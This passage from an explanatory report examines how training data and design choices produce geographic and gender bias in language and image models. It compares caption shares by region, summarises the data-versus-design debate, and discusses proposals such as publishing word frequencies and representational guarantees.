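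Collections in different languages vary much more. The table shows each region's share of captions that name a place, averaged over the subjects.

| Language of captions | Africa | South America | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.7% | 1.6% | 16.7% | 30.8% | 42.8% |
| Spanish | 2.3% | 26.4% | 11.0% | 40.9% | 18.0% |
| Greek | 3.8% | 3.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% | 20.2% |
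| Japanese | 1.7% | 1.4% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| Hindi | 1.0% | 0.2% | 92.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

Mixing equal numbers of English and Spanish captions would raise South America's share from 1.6% to 14%, well above its share of about 5% of the world's population. Africa's share would fall from 3.7% to 3%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there. The distortions of English and Spanish captions offset each other for South America, but not for Africa. Basu and colleagues tested no African language, and captions in Swahili or Hausa might well mention Africa more.

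Nayeem and Rafiei's results for Wikipedia are also relevant to mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text. The United States' share of located captions was 20% in English and 8.5% in a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. But the ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the non-English sample, and the correlation with GDP was 0.74. The smaller share for the United States therefore did not mean a much larger share for poor countries. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation for mBERT, though image captions may differ from the articles around them.

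The variety of a country's data also matters, as well as how often the country appears. Basu and colleagues measured how varied each country's images were and found only a moderate correlation with their number (0.54 in Re-LAION2B-en). Norway had more images than Mexico, but they were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. Mexico's images covered more subjects, including police and migrants, so greater variety does not always make a country look better.

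### Is bias a problem of data or of design?

If every corpus has distortions, developers could look for remedies in the model instead. Writers often cite two 2021 publications as opposites, one emphasizing the data and the other the model, though their arguments are compatible.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that size does not guarantee diversity, because several stages of data collection favour the same people. Young people and people in rich countries have better internet access. Harassment drives some groups off popular sites, and web crawlers are less likely to find small sites that few others link to. Filtering adds to the imbalance. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data by selecting web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Another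 corpus excluded every page with any of about 400 "bad words", some of which gay and transgender people use about themselves. The researchers recommended deciding what to include in a corpus, rather than collecting as much as possible and removing the worst.

They did not measure how much each stage changes the final text, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what else the GPT-3 filter removed. Later experiments support their concern about filters. In the study of 100 billion images, quality filters made the models much worse at telling which country a photo came from. Although size does not guarantee diversity, the same study showed that it can help small groups even when the mixture stays the same, as it did for captions in Telugu.

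Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, objected to treating data as the only cause of algorithmic bias. Real-world data is messy, and developers cannot foresee every feature that will cause harm. They also make choices that affect under-represented groups even if the data stays the same, such as how long to train. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can harm small groups most. Chan and colleagues' models, for example, first favoured the country mentioned more often and only later learned to compare areas. Another choice is whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the model and adds random noise. A pattern that occurs in only a few examples may disappear in the noise.

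*Bias in the Machine* summarises Hooker's argument that developers can correct bias through data only if they know in advance which characteristics matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. Bender and colleagues similarly argue that audits can find bias only against groups that the auditors think to check. For countries, the first of Hooker's conditions is easy to meet but the second is hard. More than half of the English captions that Basu and colleagues examined named no place, as did over 80% of the captions for kitchens. A model can also infer a country from clues such as currencies and surnames, which would remain uneven even if a developer balanced the country names.

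Girrbach and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's bias comes from its data. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", they calculated what share of the images with that word in their captions showed women. They also measured how strongly models associated the word with women. These shares predicted 57% to 71% of the variation between words in a CLIP model, depending on the test images, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

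The remainder includes measurement error and indirect patterns in the data, so it does not measure the effect of design alone. The first figure can also miss some effects of design, because a model that leaned towards men by the same amount for every word would leave the variation between words unchanged. Stable Diffusion shows signs of such a lean, since it produced mostly men for many words that appear mostly with women in the data. The researchers could not draw conclusions about race, because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

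Girrbach and colleagues summarise two other studies that compared models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on a collection of two billion images. In one, the larger collection doubled the models' gender bias. In the other, by Birhane and colleagues, it made some large models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals, by 65% and 69%, but made some smaller models less likely to do so. The same change in data had opposite effects in different models, which is hard to explain if bias is purely a data problem or purely a design problem.

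### Publishing word frequencies

Zhou and colleagues recommended that developers publish how often each word occurs in their training data. Such counts would have shown whether the text added for mBERT mentioned countries more evenly than BERT's training data did, though they would not remove any distortion.

A plain word count merges Georgia the country with Georgia the American state, and Turkey with the bird if it ignores capital letters. Zhou and colleagues had to exclude several such names from their study. Counts also do not show what is written about a place. Counts by language and subject, with ambiguous names separated, would be more useful.

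Developers have adopted this proposal only indirectly. The developers of OLMo, Pythia and mmBERT made their training data public, so anyone with enough computing power can count the words. Girrbach and colleagues have released labels for the people in LAION-400M. No developer of a leading commercial model appears to publish word frequencies.

Dataset documentation also remains patchy. Nayeem and Rafiei examined it for 11 text benchmarks and the five image collections. All 16 describe where their content came from, but only the image collections include usable details such as web addresses or language tags. None provides a way to check which users or places its results apply to. They did not look for word frequencies, so this is only indirect evidence about how often datasets report them.

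### Guaranteeing a minimum quality

In 2022 Zhou and colleagues proposed "representational guarantees", a minimum quality of representation for important names. They did not specify how to provide these guarantees, but suggested three criteria for judging quality.

Consistency means that all country names have the same number of tokens. BERT had no single token for the names of 59 of the 193 UN member states, and adding them would enlarge its vocabulary by only 0.2%. For the 34 names of more than one word, developers would have to allow tokens that contain spaces. But giving a name its own token does not make it appear more often in the training text, and in Arabic, names that are also ordinary words were harder to recognise as single tokens.

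**Distinctiveness** means that country names are equally distinct from one another. A developer could meet a minimum standard for this by pushing all the names apart, even those of countries that are alike. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how similar the names should be, which is an unsolved problem.

**Recognisability** means that a model can produce every country's name when it is the right answer. This is easier to test, but a model could reach a minimum accuracy by guessing. In the twenty-country experiment, accuracy rose for the chosen countries, but BERT guessed them more than twice as often. A guarantee would therefore also have to limit wrong guesses, or use factual questions about each country instead.

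Someone would also have to decide which names qualify. A list based on United Nations membership would leave out Taiwan and Kosovo, and a guarantee for countries would not help regions within them.

No developer appears to guarantee how well a finished model will represent each country. MetaCLIP 2's developers came closest by favouring rare concepts when selecting images, but this controls only what goes into training.

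### Training models on several viewpoints

Zhou and colleagues also suggested further training to give models a variety of distortions, which could provide new perspectives. For example, a user could compare how a model trained on Kenyan newspapers and one trained on British newspapers describe the same election.

Some models are already adapted to particular languages or regions, such as Jais for Arabic and N-ATLaS for Nigerian languages. But their developers mainly wanted better performance in those languages, and regional training does not reliably produce a regional viewpoint. The four models adapted for India, for instance, did not move closer to Indian public opinion. Having a single model per country would also hide disagreements within each country.

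Comparing several viewpoints is useful where informed people disagree, as they may about how similar two countries are, but it does not supply missing facts. If none of the models has learned Chad's population, comparing their answers will not reveal it.
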